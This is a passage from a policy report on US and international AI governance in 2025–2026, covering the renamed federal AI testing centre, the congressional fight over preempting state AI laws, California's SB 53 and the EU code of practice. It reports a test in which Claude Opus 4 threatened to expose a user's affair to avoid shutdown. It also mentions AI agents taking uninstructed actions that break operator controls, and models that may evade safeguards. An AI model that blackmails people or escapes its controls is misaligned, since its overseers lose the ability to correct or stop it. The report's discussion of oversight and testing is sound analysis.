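Much of the centre's published work has concerned Chinese models. NIST's list of its evaluations includes several DeepSeek models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone can download these models, so the centre needs nobody's permission to test them, and the evaluations serve the competition with China as well as safety. The centre still depends on developers for access to unreleased American models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier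 approach. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a national security risk.

One project has continued under all of the centre's names. In February 2025 the company Scale AI agreed to develop tests with what was then the AI Safety Institute, and the first, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a particular substance. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the approximately 30 frontier models Scale tested answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best about two-thirds. Models usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Contrary to the researchers'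 expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

By October 2026 the centre had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is the "CAISSI" in FedScoop's title. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, the federal government had begun to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," though some experts considered the new term more aspirational than accurate. The new term does not refer to the far more powerful systems that OpenAI's founders wrote about in 2023. This renaming changed almost nothing about the centre's work, since the task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI."

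Under this name the centre has taken up the risk of AI agents acting without instructions, which the 2025 list did not mention. The list's focus was "demonstrable risks," with weapons and cyberattacks as examples. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out advice for incidents in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that break through their operator's controls. It recommended that developers monitor agents for unexpected activity, be able to shut them down, strengthen containment before restarting them, notify the government and share information with the public. All ten practices are voluntary. In November the centre published a draft on how to measure "uplift," the extra help that AI gives a person, and NIST invited comments until February 2027.

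The renaming did not end the American centre's work, but the centre has become less stable and less open. ABC News reported that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), and the head of NIST has run the centre since.

In June 2026 officials also told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The centre did issue guidance in October and November, and NIST's list includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August,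 so ABC News's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The pause still matters because the centre cannot give companies orders and can influence them mainly by telling the public what it found.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to the national cyber director and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Platformer quotes Kratsios complaining that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear." ABC News reported that some critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money.

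The Commerce Department can easily rename or reorganise the centre because no law establishes it. A House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By August 2026, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is consistent with its March 2025 filing.

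### The international network

The institutes' joint organisation also dropped "safety" from its name. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. After Britain and the United States had both renamed their institutes, the members adopted the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. They have published a list of good practices and unsolved problems in testing AI under that name. Britain and the United States also continued to work together directly, and NIST lists a joint project from 2026.

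The new name describes the members' work reasonably well. They try to make their testing methods consistent, so that a test in London and a test in Tokyo give comparable results. Google's plan for countries to accept one another's tests would require governments to agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, and so would an international inspectorate. But the network has no authority over developers and cannot make its members publish their findings.

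## What did the companies tell Congress about licensing and state laws?

Two years after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told another Senate committee on 8 May 2025 that a heavy-handed system of government approval for AI would be "disastrous." Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July, but the White House and some members of Congress kept trying to override state AI laws. By the end of November 2026 Congress had not overridden them or passed its own rules for frontier models.

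### "Disastrous"

The hearing was called "Winning the AI Race." Altman testified with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, wanted Congress to regulate AI as lightly as it had regulated the early internet.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz asked how harmful it would be to America's chances in the race if the country followed the EU and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI." Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Su and Smith agreed, and Smith also warned against state preapproval requirements.

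Cruz's two examples, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 1047, did not fit his description. The AI Act does not make developers of general-purpose models wait for a government's permission to release them, and SB 1047 would not have made them wait either. Cruz also said SB 1047 was "overwhelmingly defeated," but it failed only because Newsom vetoed it. The closest proposal to prior approval was the licence Altman had requested in 2023. Altman could have objected to the words "heavy handed" and defended a lighter licence, but he did not mention licensing.

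Altman cited competition. He said AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and that if American rules held back any of these, people would choose a better product from somewhere else. This is an argument against restrictive rules in general. He did not explain why a safety review of the few most powerful models, the only ones he had wanted to license in 2023, would make the United States lose its lead.

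Some accounts made Altman's answer broader than it was. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), a report for the website Tech Policy Press, said he had called it disastrous to require developers "to vet their systems before rolling them out." But a developer can vet a model, or pay someone else to, without asking a government for permission to release it. Later in the hearing, Altman told Senator John Hickenlooper that external testers were "a critical part of that process" at OpenAI, but Hickenlooper had asked only about voluntary evaluations. Nobody asked Altman about mandatory tests that could not be used to block a release, which is roughly what Anthropic had proposed in March.

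Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, and that some policy was good, but that it could easily go too far. He said he had become more afraid of that "as I have learned more about how the world works." This was the closest he came to explaining why he had changed his mind, and he gave no example of what he had learned.

He added that people want to trust AI products the way they trust an aeroplane, without doing the safety testing themselves. The comparison weakens his argument, because aircraft need prior approval.

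As an example of the burden of regulation, Altman told Senator Eric Schmitt that OpenAI's new products often reached Europe late because of a "long process before a model can go out." The delays were real, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models can't have directly caused them, because those duties did not begin until August 2025. Europe's privacy and competition laws are more likely causes.

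### Standards and written answers

Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set standards. "I do not think we need it," Altman said. "It can be helpful." The other three said yes. Cantwell's version of the exchange, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), adds bracketed words that make the question about NIST supporting the development of standards, so Altman's reply sounds slightly more dismissive.

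Although Smith said "yes," his position was similar to Altman's. He said that industry usually creates standards and NIST then adopts them. Altman told Cruz that he was nervous about setting standards too early but content for a government body to make them official once the industry had worked them out. Smith put more emphasis on the next step, an American effort to make sure that "the world buys into these standards."

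In his written reply to Cantwell after the hearing, Altman was more positive about NIST than he had been in his spoken answer. He wrote that it could improve the science of testing models, give companies a common vocabulary for safety and security, and help develop technical standards for AI agents. He added that several countries were proposing ways to manage the risks of frontier systems, and suggested that NIST could harmonise these approaches "to help American products get to new markets." This suggestion, which he justified on commercial grounds, was the closest he came to international oversight in anything he told the committee.

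Schatz asked whether OpenAI still stood by its earlier promises. Altman wrote that the company "remains committed to fulfilling" the Seoul commitments. He wrote only that OpenAI continued to prioritise safe, secure and transparent development when answering about its voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. He did not say that OpenAI still stood by those commitments, though he may simply have been avoiding praise for anything associated with Biden.

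In several other answers, Altman described company practices instead of public rules. When Senator Edward Markey asked whether AI needed guardrails to prevent harm, Altman wrote, "Yes and we have usage policies." When Senator Jacky Rosen asked whether voluntary cybersecurity standards for large models would help people trust them, he described OpenAI's security measures but did not say whether standards would help. Asked about working with the United Arab Emirates, he wrote that OpenAI's foreign partnerships would follow security and compliance standards set by the US government. None of the written questions to Altman concerned a licensing agency or an international agency, and he did not mention either.

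### A ten-year ban on state laws

In his final question, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that "one Federal approach focused on light touch" sounded great. Smith said yes and added that the federal government should be able to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews," a position that left more room for regulation than anything Altman said that day.

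Three days later, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to Trump's budget bill. It would bar state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI, general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and criminal penalties.

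The moratorium was far broader than the exemption OpenAI had described in January and March, which covered state rules on the security of frontier models. No state had such a rule in force at the time. The moratorium would mostly have stopped states from enforcing laws on other subjects, such as AI in hiring or political advertising. It also contained no federal safety rule to replace them.

The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she had not known it contained the moratorium. In the Senate, a budget bill can pass by a simple majority only if its provisions mainly concern federal money. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding, so states that accepted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

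Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had already written to Congress against the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that would have exempted some such laws. A day later she abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted for removal once they had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition to it.

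### Where the companies stood

Most of the large companies had asked for preemption in some form, but few publicly defended this moratorium. Altman told Senator Cynthia Lummis that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be "quite bad," but he did not endorse a ten-year ban at the hearing. Smith's "yes" to Cruz was the companies' clearest public support, and it came before the House had published a text. Musk, the owner of xAI, campaigned against the whole budget bill that June, but because of its cost rather than the moratorium.

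The evidence of private lobbying comes from news reports. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the moratorium. A signed letter would be stronger evidence, because a trade group can lobby for something that some members want less than others. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said publicly that a ban on regulation would hold the field back.

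Anthropic openly opposed the moratorium, and Semafor reported that the company was also lobbying members of Congress against it. In a New York Times article on 5 June, Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument." He argued that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so a ten-year moratorium would restrict the states for far longer than anyone could foresee. He also argued that without a federal plan, the country would have neither state laws nor a national policy.

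Amodei also described an artificial test scenario in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. He argued that the public knew about the result only because Anthropic had chosen to publish it, and that companies might become less willing to disclose such results as their models grew more powerful and valuable. He therefore wanted a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test for severe risks and what they do about them.

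Amodei shared the moratorium supporters' worry about inconsistent state laws and was willing to let a federal transparency standard replace them. He disagreed with the supporters about timing, as he had with OpenAI over SB 1047, and wanted the states to keep their powers until Congress acted.

The supporters' case is strongest where state laws conflict. If one state requires a model to refuse certain requests and another forbids the refusal, no single product can comply with both. At the hearing, Intrator also described an expensive data centre "trapped" in a state whose later rules prevent its owner from using it fully. Start-ups also have fewer lawyers than Google to track 50 legislatures. But duties to publish a safety plan or report an accident rarely conflict, because a developer can usually satisfy them all by meeting the strictest version.

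Cruz's main precedent was also weaker than he suggested. He told the witnesses that Congress had passed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998. The original moratorium lasted three years, although Congress later extended it. It barred certain taxes but didn't stop states from regulating the internet in other ways.

### California tries again

The Senate's vote left California free to pass Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The new one dropped the earlier bill's annual audits, its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must:

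- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- protect employees who report serious dangers.

The law makes much of what the companies had promised in Seoul a legal duty, and the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for each violation. It does not require anyone's approval for a release.

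Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. It said it would prefer federal rules, but that powerful AI was advancing too quickly to put off regulation until Washington agreed. OpenAI did not oppose the bill by name, but in August Lehane wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company could then have satisfied California by signing the EU code or agreeing to CAISI's voluntary testing, without meeting the state's own requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed the bill. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed the parts that could fit with federal rules.

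New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. The two most important state laws on frontier AI therefore have much the same rules, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork, at least for these two.

### Money for candidates

The argument soon moved into election campaigns. In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally, along with his wife. The fund supported a single national framework and opposed candidates who favoured strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

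Meta announced its own fund for California that same month and another for state elections nationwide in September, promising tens of millions of dollars to each. On the other side, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, started Public First in November to support candidates who wanted AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm in February 2026.

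These funds are better evidence of priorities than most policy papers, because donors put money into them. But Brockman's gift did not come from OpenAI, and donors may not agree with everything a fund does. The sums also show how far the debate had moved since 2023. The companies and their leaders were spending heavily to influence whether states could make developers publish safety plans, a much smaller demand than requiring a licence.

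### The December order

In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were trying again to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They were circulating new language that they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill, but they could not find enough support.

Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, which Cruz had also chosen as leverage in June. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or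 Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has consistently argued that an executive order cannot cancel a state law. The administration also sought to override state laws through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC had no such authority.

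Pressure on states may change their laws even without a court ruling, as it may have in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and both the Justice Department and xAI sued over it. Broadband Breakfast reports that before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, since Polis had disliked parts of the original when he signed it and the legislature had already delayed it once.

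### What Congress was considering in 2026

Later proposals in Congress were more moderate than the 2025 moratorium. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years instead of ten, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the preemption would apply to laws on developing AI. This is narrower than the 2025 version, which included automated decision systems of all kinds.

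In exchange, developers would accept federal duties. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

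On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. Its requirements would depend on a developer's size. They include independent audits, reports of serious incidents, published descriptions of models, and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The listed requirements include the audits Altman wanted in 2023, but not the licence he also wanted.

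The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those three areas are the core of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Laws already in force might be exempt because of the word "new", but a court could well have to decide. States could still apply their general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases.

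By November, the main dispute was whether federal rules should be a ceiling or a floor for state rules. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report a dangerous incident and California wanted the report within five, a ceiling would make California accept 15 days, while a floor would let it require five and override only weaker state rules. On 19 November Trahan proposed a floor. That would please states that want strict rules, but it would also let the differences between states that the companies say they want to avoid return. Someone would also have to decide when one rule is more protective than another, which is easy for deadlines but hard for different kinds of audit.

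Neither version was close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the full House by mid-September. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the prospects for a federal floor, but Trump could veto it.

The table gives the companies' positions with their dates, because some may have changed since.

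| Company | What it wanted from federal law | What it wanted for state laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One light-touch framework (May 2025) | Credit for companies that had signed federal or EU agreements (August 2025) |
| Microsoft | A federal lead on product safety and pre-release reviews (May 2025) | A pause on comprehensive laws (May 2025) |
| Google | A national framework focused on security (March 2025), and later perhaps a special regulatory organisation | Preemption for frontier models (March 2025) |
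| Meta | No restrictions on open models (March 2025) | Fewer differences between states (March 2025), with campaign money from August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Compulsory publication of safety practices (June 2025) | Freedom to act until Congress does (June 2025), with campaign money in February 2026 |
| xAI | Not reported | Sued over Colorado's AI Act (by May 2026) |

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic would all accept one national standard. They disagree about how much it should require, and of the four, only Anthropic has campaigned for states to keep their powers in the meantime.

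### What an international rule would build on

Preemption is a domestic question, but it determines which American rules an international agreement could build on. If Congress had passed the moratorium and nothing else, an international body that supervised national regulators would have had almost no American rules to check for ten years. The United States could still have signed a treaty, which can override state law, but Congress would probably have had to write the domestic rules from scratch.

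Smith made a related argument at the May 2025 hearing, when Senator Todd Young asked what would happen if the United States adopted no standards. Smith said that Congress never passed a general privacy law while Europe passed two, and that most sizeable American companies now follow the European rules at home because it is more efficient. He told Young that to influence other countries, "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing." He wanted a light set of American rules that could become a basis for "reciprocity and interoperability" with other countries. The same reasoning applies to a stricter regime, because a government that asks others to accept inspections will be more persuasive if it already requires them at home.

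Preempting state laws does not have to weaken international oversight. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, so a federal regulator with power over frontier developers would be a far better partner for an international agency than California's Attorney General. A strong federal law that replaced state laws would probably be the best foundation. The danger is that Congress would remove state laws first and leave the federal law for later, when the companies would have less reason to want one.

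California's SB 53, unlike any federal law, requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they take international standards into account. Developers do not have to follow those standards. But if governments agreed on a safety standard for frontier models, California could make companies tell the public what they were doing about it.

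## Which calls for international oversight survived in 2025?

Some support for international oversight survived in 2025, even though frontier AI companies spent much of the year asking the US government for lighter rules. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, kept calling for international institutions, and in November OpenAI wrote about working with several governments and possibly slowing AI development. All six frontier companies except Meta signed at least part of a European code that covers the safety of advanced models. Some of the companies' employees also signed public appeals for international limits. However, none of the six companies asked for a new international body that could inspect developers.

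### Hassabis and Google

Hassabis said in an interview at the Paris summit in February 2025 that norms and rules for AI had to be international, because "otherwise you'll get nations competing." Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that he had no specific plan for achieving this and that the world's record on climate made him pessimistic.

In early 2025, Hassabis also proposed a research collaboration on AGI modelled on CERN, a body like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects, and a kind of technical United Nations through which many countries would help decide how to use the results. A laboratory like CERN would have no authority over companies that stayed outside it, so the monitoring body would have to supervise them. In October 2023, he had said only that an equivalent of the IAEA might come "one day," after a scientific panel and a research centre. He was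 therefore firmer about international oversight in early 2025 than in 2023, when OpenAI was its most vocal advocate.

Hassabis's later statements that year were vaguer. In April he said he wanted international standards for how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them (Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, 2025). He said this question kept him up at night, but he did not name an institution that would enforce the standards. In June he told a London audience that international cooperation was necessary but "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context" (AFP, *International agreement on AI 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief*, 2025). But at Davos in January 2026 he again mentioned an "international CERN equivalent for AI" (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2026).

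By contrast, in its official March filing on the AI Action Plan, Google wanted other countries to accept tests by a developer's own government, and said governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. An inspector who could stop an unsafe project would be such a checkpoint. In July, Google complained that European rules might slow approvals or expose trade secrets. Many companies would have the same objections to international inspection.

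The filing is better evidence of what Google wanted from governments than Hassabis's interviews, because it was a formal request from the company. Hassabis was answering interviewers' questions, and Google did not turn his answers into a proposal. When he published a detailed plan for an American watchdog in July 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described it as a "personal manifesto."

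But in February 2025 Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, co-wrote the post in which Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons and argued that democracies should lead in AI. He defended the decision to Perrigo by saying that the world had become more dangerous. He evidently saw no contradiction between helping Western governments compete and wanting international rules, and Amodei took a similar position in Paris. Hassabis's statements are good evidence that one of the most powerful people in the industry still wanted international oversight, but they do little to show that Google would have lobbied for it.

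### What Europe's code requires

The EU's AI Act placed new duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. On 10 July, the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies meet these duties. Independent experts had drafted it over nearly a year. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

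Signing the code is voluntary, but obeying the law is not. As Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains, a company that refuses to sign is still bound by the AI Act and has to show in some other way that it complies. A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to:

- assess the severe risks of each model, and send a report on them to the EU's AI Office before releasing it;
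- have qualified outside evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff, with some exceptions, for instance when it has searched for evaluators and found none;
- state which kinds of attackers its security measures are meant to stop, including its own employees;
- report serious incidents quickly, within two days if a model has badly disrupted critical infrastructure and within five after a serious cybersecurity breach.

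The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it, so the code does not create a licensing requirement. The AI Act itself goes further and gives the office full inspection powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can evaluate a model directly if a company's documents are insufficient or if the EU's scientific panel issues an alert. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, and a company that refuses faces a fine.

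These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The companies that signed in 2025 therefore knew about the powers but were not yet subject to them.

### Who signed it

OpenAI announced within days of the code's publication that it intended to sign if European governments approved the text. In the announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI complained that regulation had too often been the focus in Europe and said it was time to "flip the script." Most of the announcement was about data centres, education and other business the company hoped to do there, so it was hardly an appeal for regulation.

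Anthropic followed on 21 July and was warmer, writing that the code advanced "transparency, safety and accountability," which Anthropic had long supported. Google waited until 30 July and listed its reservations in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. Microsoft, Amazon and IBM also signed.

Meta had refused on 18 July to sign the EU's AI code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI," according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He objected that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The passages that Bloomberg Law quotes do not identify a particular safety measure, so it is hard to tell how much of Meta's objection concerned oversight of dangerous models rather than copyright or paperwork.

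xAI was more specific. It signed only the safety and security chapter and said the rest of the AI Act and the code contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation," as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach." According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI must show in other ways that it meets the law's transparency and copyright duties. So xAI, which had barely met the deadline for its own safety framework in February, accepted the chapter closest to what OpenAI's founders had proposed in 2023 and rejected the two that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

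The signatures are not strong evidence that the companies wanted foreign supervision, because the AI Act would apply to them anyway and signing made it easier to comply. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. OpenAI also used the code in its August proposal to Governor Newsom about California's rules.

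Still, companies had a real choice, as Meta's refusal to sign showed, and signing carried some political risk. The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, only days after publishing an AI Action Plan that criticised burdensome international rules. Five of the six frontier companies signed all or part of the code anyway. They were evidently willing to accept a foreign authority's right to examine their models, at least when refusing would have risked their access to a large market. That makes it harder to believe that such supervision would be unworkable, but it doesn't show whether any of them would have asked for it.

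### OpenAI's post of November 2025

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, a short post published on 6 November 2025, is the best evidence that OpenAI itself had partly changed course. In its March filing, the company had justified every chapter by comparison with China and never discussed an AI system escaping human control. In the November post, OpenAI did not mention China. It called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and wrote that no one should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them," which it said would take more technical work.

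OpenAI also thought these systems were getting closer. It wrote that AI seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%," and expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

OpenAI's first recommendation was that the leading laboratories agree on shared safety principles, tell one another about new risks, and share "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics," meaning ways to keep competition from pushing them to cut corners. OpenAI gave the example of common standards for "AI control evaluations," which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them. It compared the process to the development of building codes and fire standards. That comparison supports stronger oversight than OpenAI proposed, because building codes save lives partly through inspectors who can bar people from using unsafe buildings,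 and OpenAI did not suggest an inspector for AI.

On public oversight, OpenAI described two possible futures. In the first, AI spreads like earlier technologies and society has time to adapt. OpenAI put the systems of 2025 roughly in this category. It wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" for most developers and almost all uses of these systems, and no "50-state patchwork." In the second, superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt. OpenAI wrote that the industry would then probably have to coordinate with the governments and agencies of several countries, including the safety institutes, particularly on preventing bioterrorism and on AI that improves itself.

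The founders' 2023 plan also proposed leaving existing systems mostly alone and saving strong measures for far more capable ones. But for those later systems, the founders wanted an international authority with its own powers. In 2025, OpenAI wanted only to "work closely" with national agencies, and some of these, like CAISI, could test a model only if the developer agreed. OpenAI reasoned that if AI moved too fast for society to adapt normally, "typical regulation" could not do much either. One could equally conclude that governments should set up stronger institutions before they need them, as the founders had argued.

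OpenAI's mention of a possible slowdown attracted the most attention, but the company did not propose one. It wrote that safety research could inform global decisions such as "whether the whole field should slow development to more carefully study these systems" as they approach the ability to improve themselves repeatedly. It did not say who would make the decision, what evidence would justify a slowdown or how anyone would enforce it. Even so, the idea is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument in March that new rules would help China catch up, because a slowdown of "the whole field" would have to include Chinese developers.

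The table compares OpenAI's November recommendations and the EU's rules with the powers of the authority that OpenAI's founders had proposed in 2023.

| Power proposed in 2023 | OpenAI, November 2025 | EU law and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Not mentioned | Yes, including source code, from August 2026 |
| Require audits | Not mentioned | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
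| Test compliance with safety standards | Laboratories agree on standards, but nobody checks compliance | Yes, from August 2026 |
| Restrict deployment | No one should deploy superintelligence they cannot control, but no enforcement | Yes, within the EU |
| Set security requirements | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Track computing power and energy use | Not mentioned | Developers must report models above a computing threshold and document energy use |
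| Limit the yearly growth of capability | A slowdown as a possible global decision | No |

The EU's rules are therefore much closer to OpenAI's 2023 proposal than OpenAI's own positions in 2025 were. But EU rules bind only developers that offer their models in Europe, so a company could avoid them by staying out of that market or keeping a model for internal use. The authority that OpenAI's founders proposed would have covered every project above the threshold, wherever it was.

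OpenAI's post is moderately strong evidence against a simple story of retreat, because it shows that by November the company was again willing to discuss loss of control and cooperation among governments in public. But a blog post is easy to publish, and in most of its recommendations OpenAI did not ask any government to do anything specific. The company made more concrete international proposals in 2026.

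### Employees and their employers

Two public appeals in the autumn of 2025 asked for much more than OpenAI did. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the first, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which appeared on 22 September during the UN General Assembly. In it, more than 200 prominent people urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms." The organisers left the exact limits to later negotiation, but their examples include bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, help to make weapons of mass destruction, or cannot be shut down.

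The organisers also suggested that enforcement could work through a treaty between states, with national regulators licensing advanced systems and requiring safety audits, and an independent body modelled on the IAEA checking compliance. This plan combines the licensing that Altman had requested from the Senate with the inspectorate that OpenAI's founders proposed six days later. The organisers cautioned that their explanations might not match every signatory's views, so a signature shows support for enforceable limits in general but not necessarily for this plan.

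The signatories included several people in senior positions at frontier companies: Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is also on the list, but he may have signed later, because the list has grown since September 2025 and does not show signing dates. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) adds that scientists at Microsoft signed.

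The campaign lists organisations separately from individuals, so an employee's signature does not count as the employer's. More than 90 organisations have signed, including the Chinese developer Z.ai, but none of the six frontier companies has. The American companies already had red lines of a kind in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's, for example, commits the company to halt development if a model reaches a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, until adequate safeguards are in place. Under a treaty, the company would no longer decide whether a model had crossed the line.

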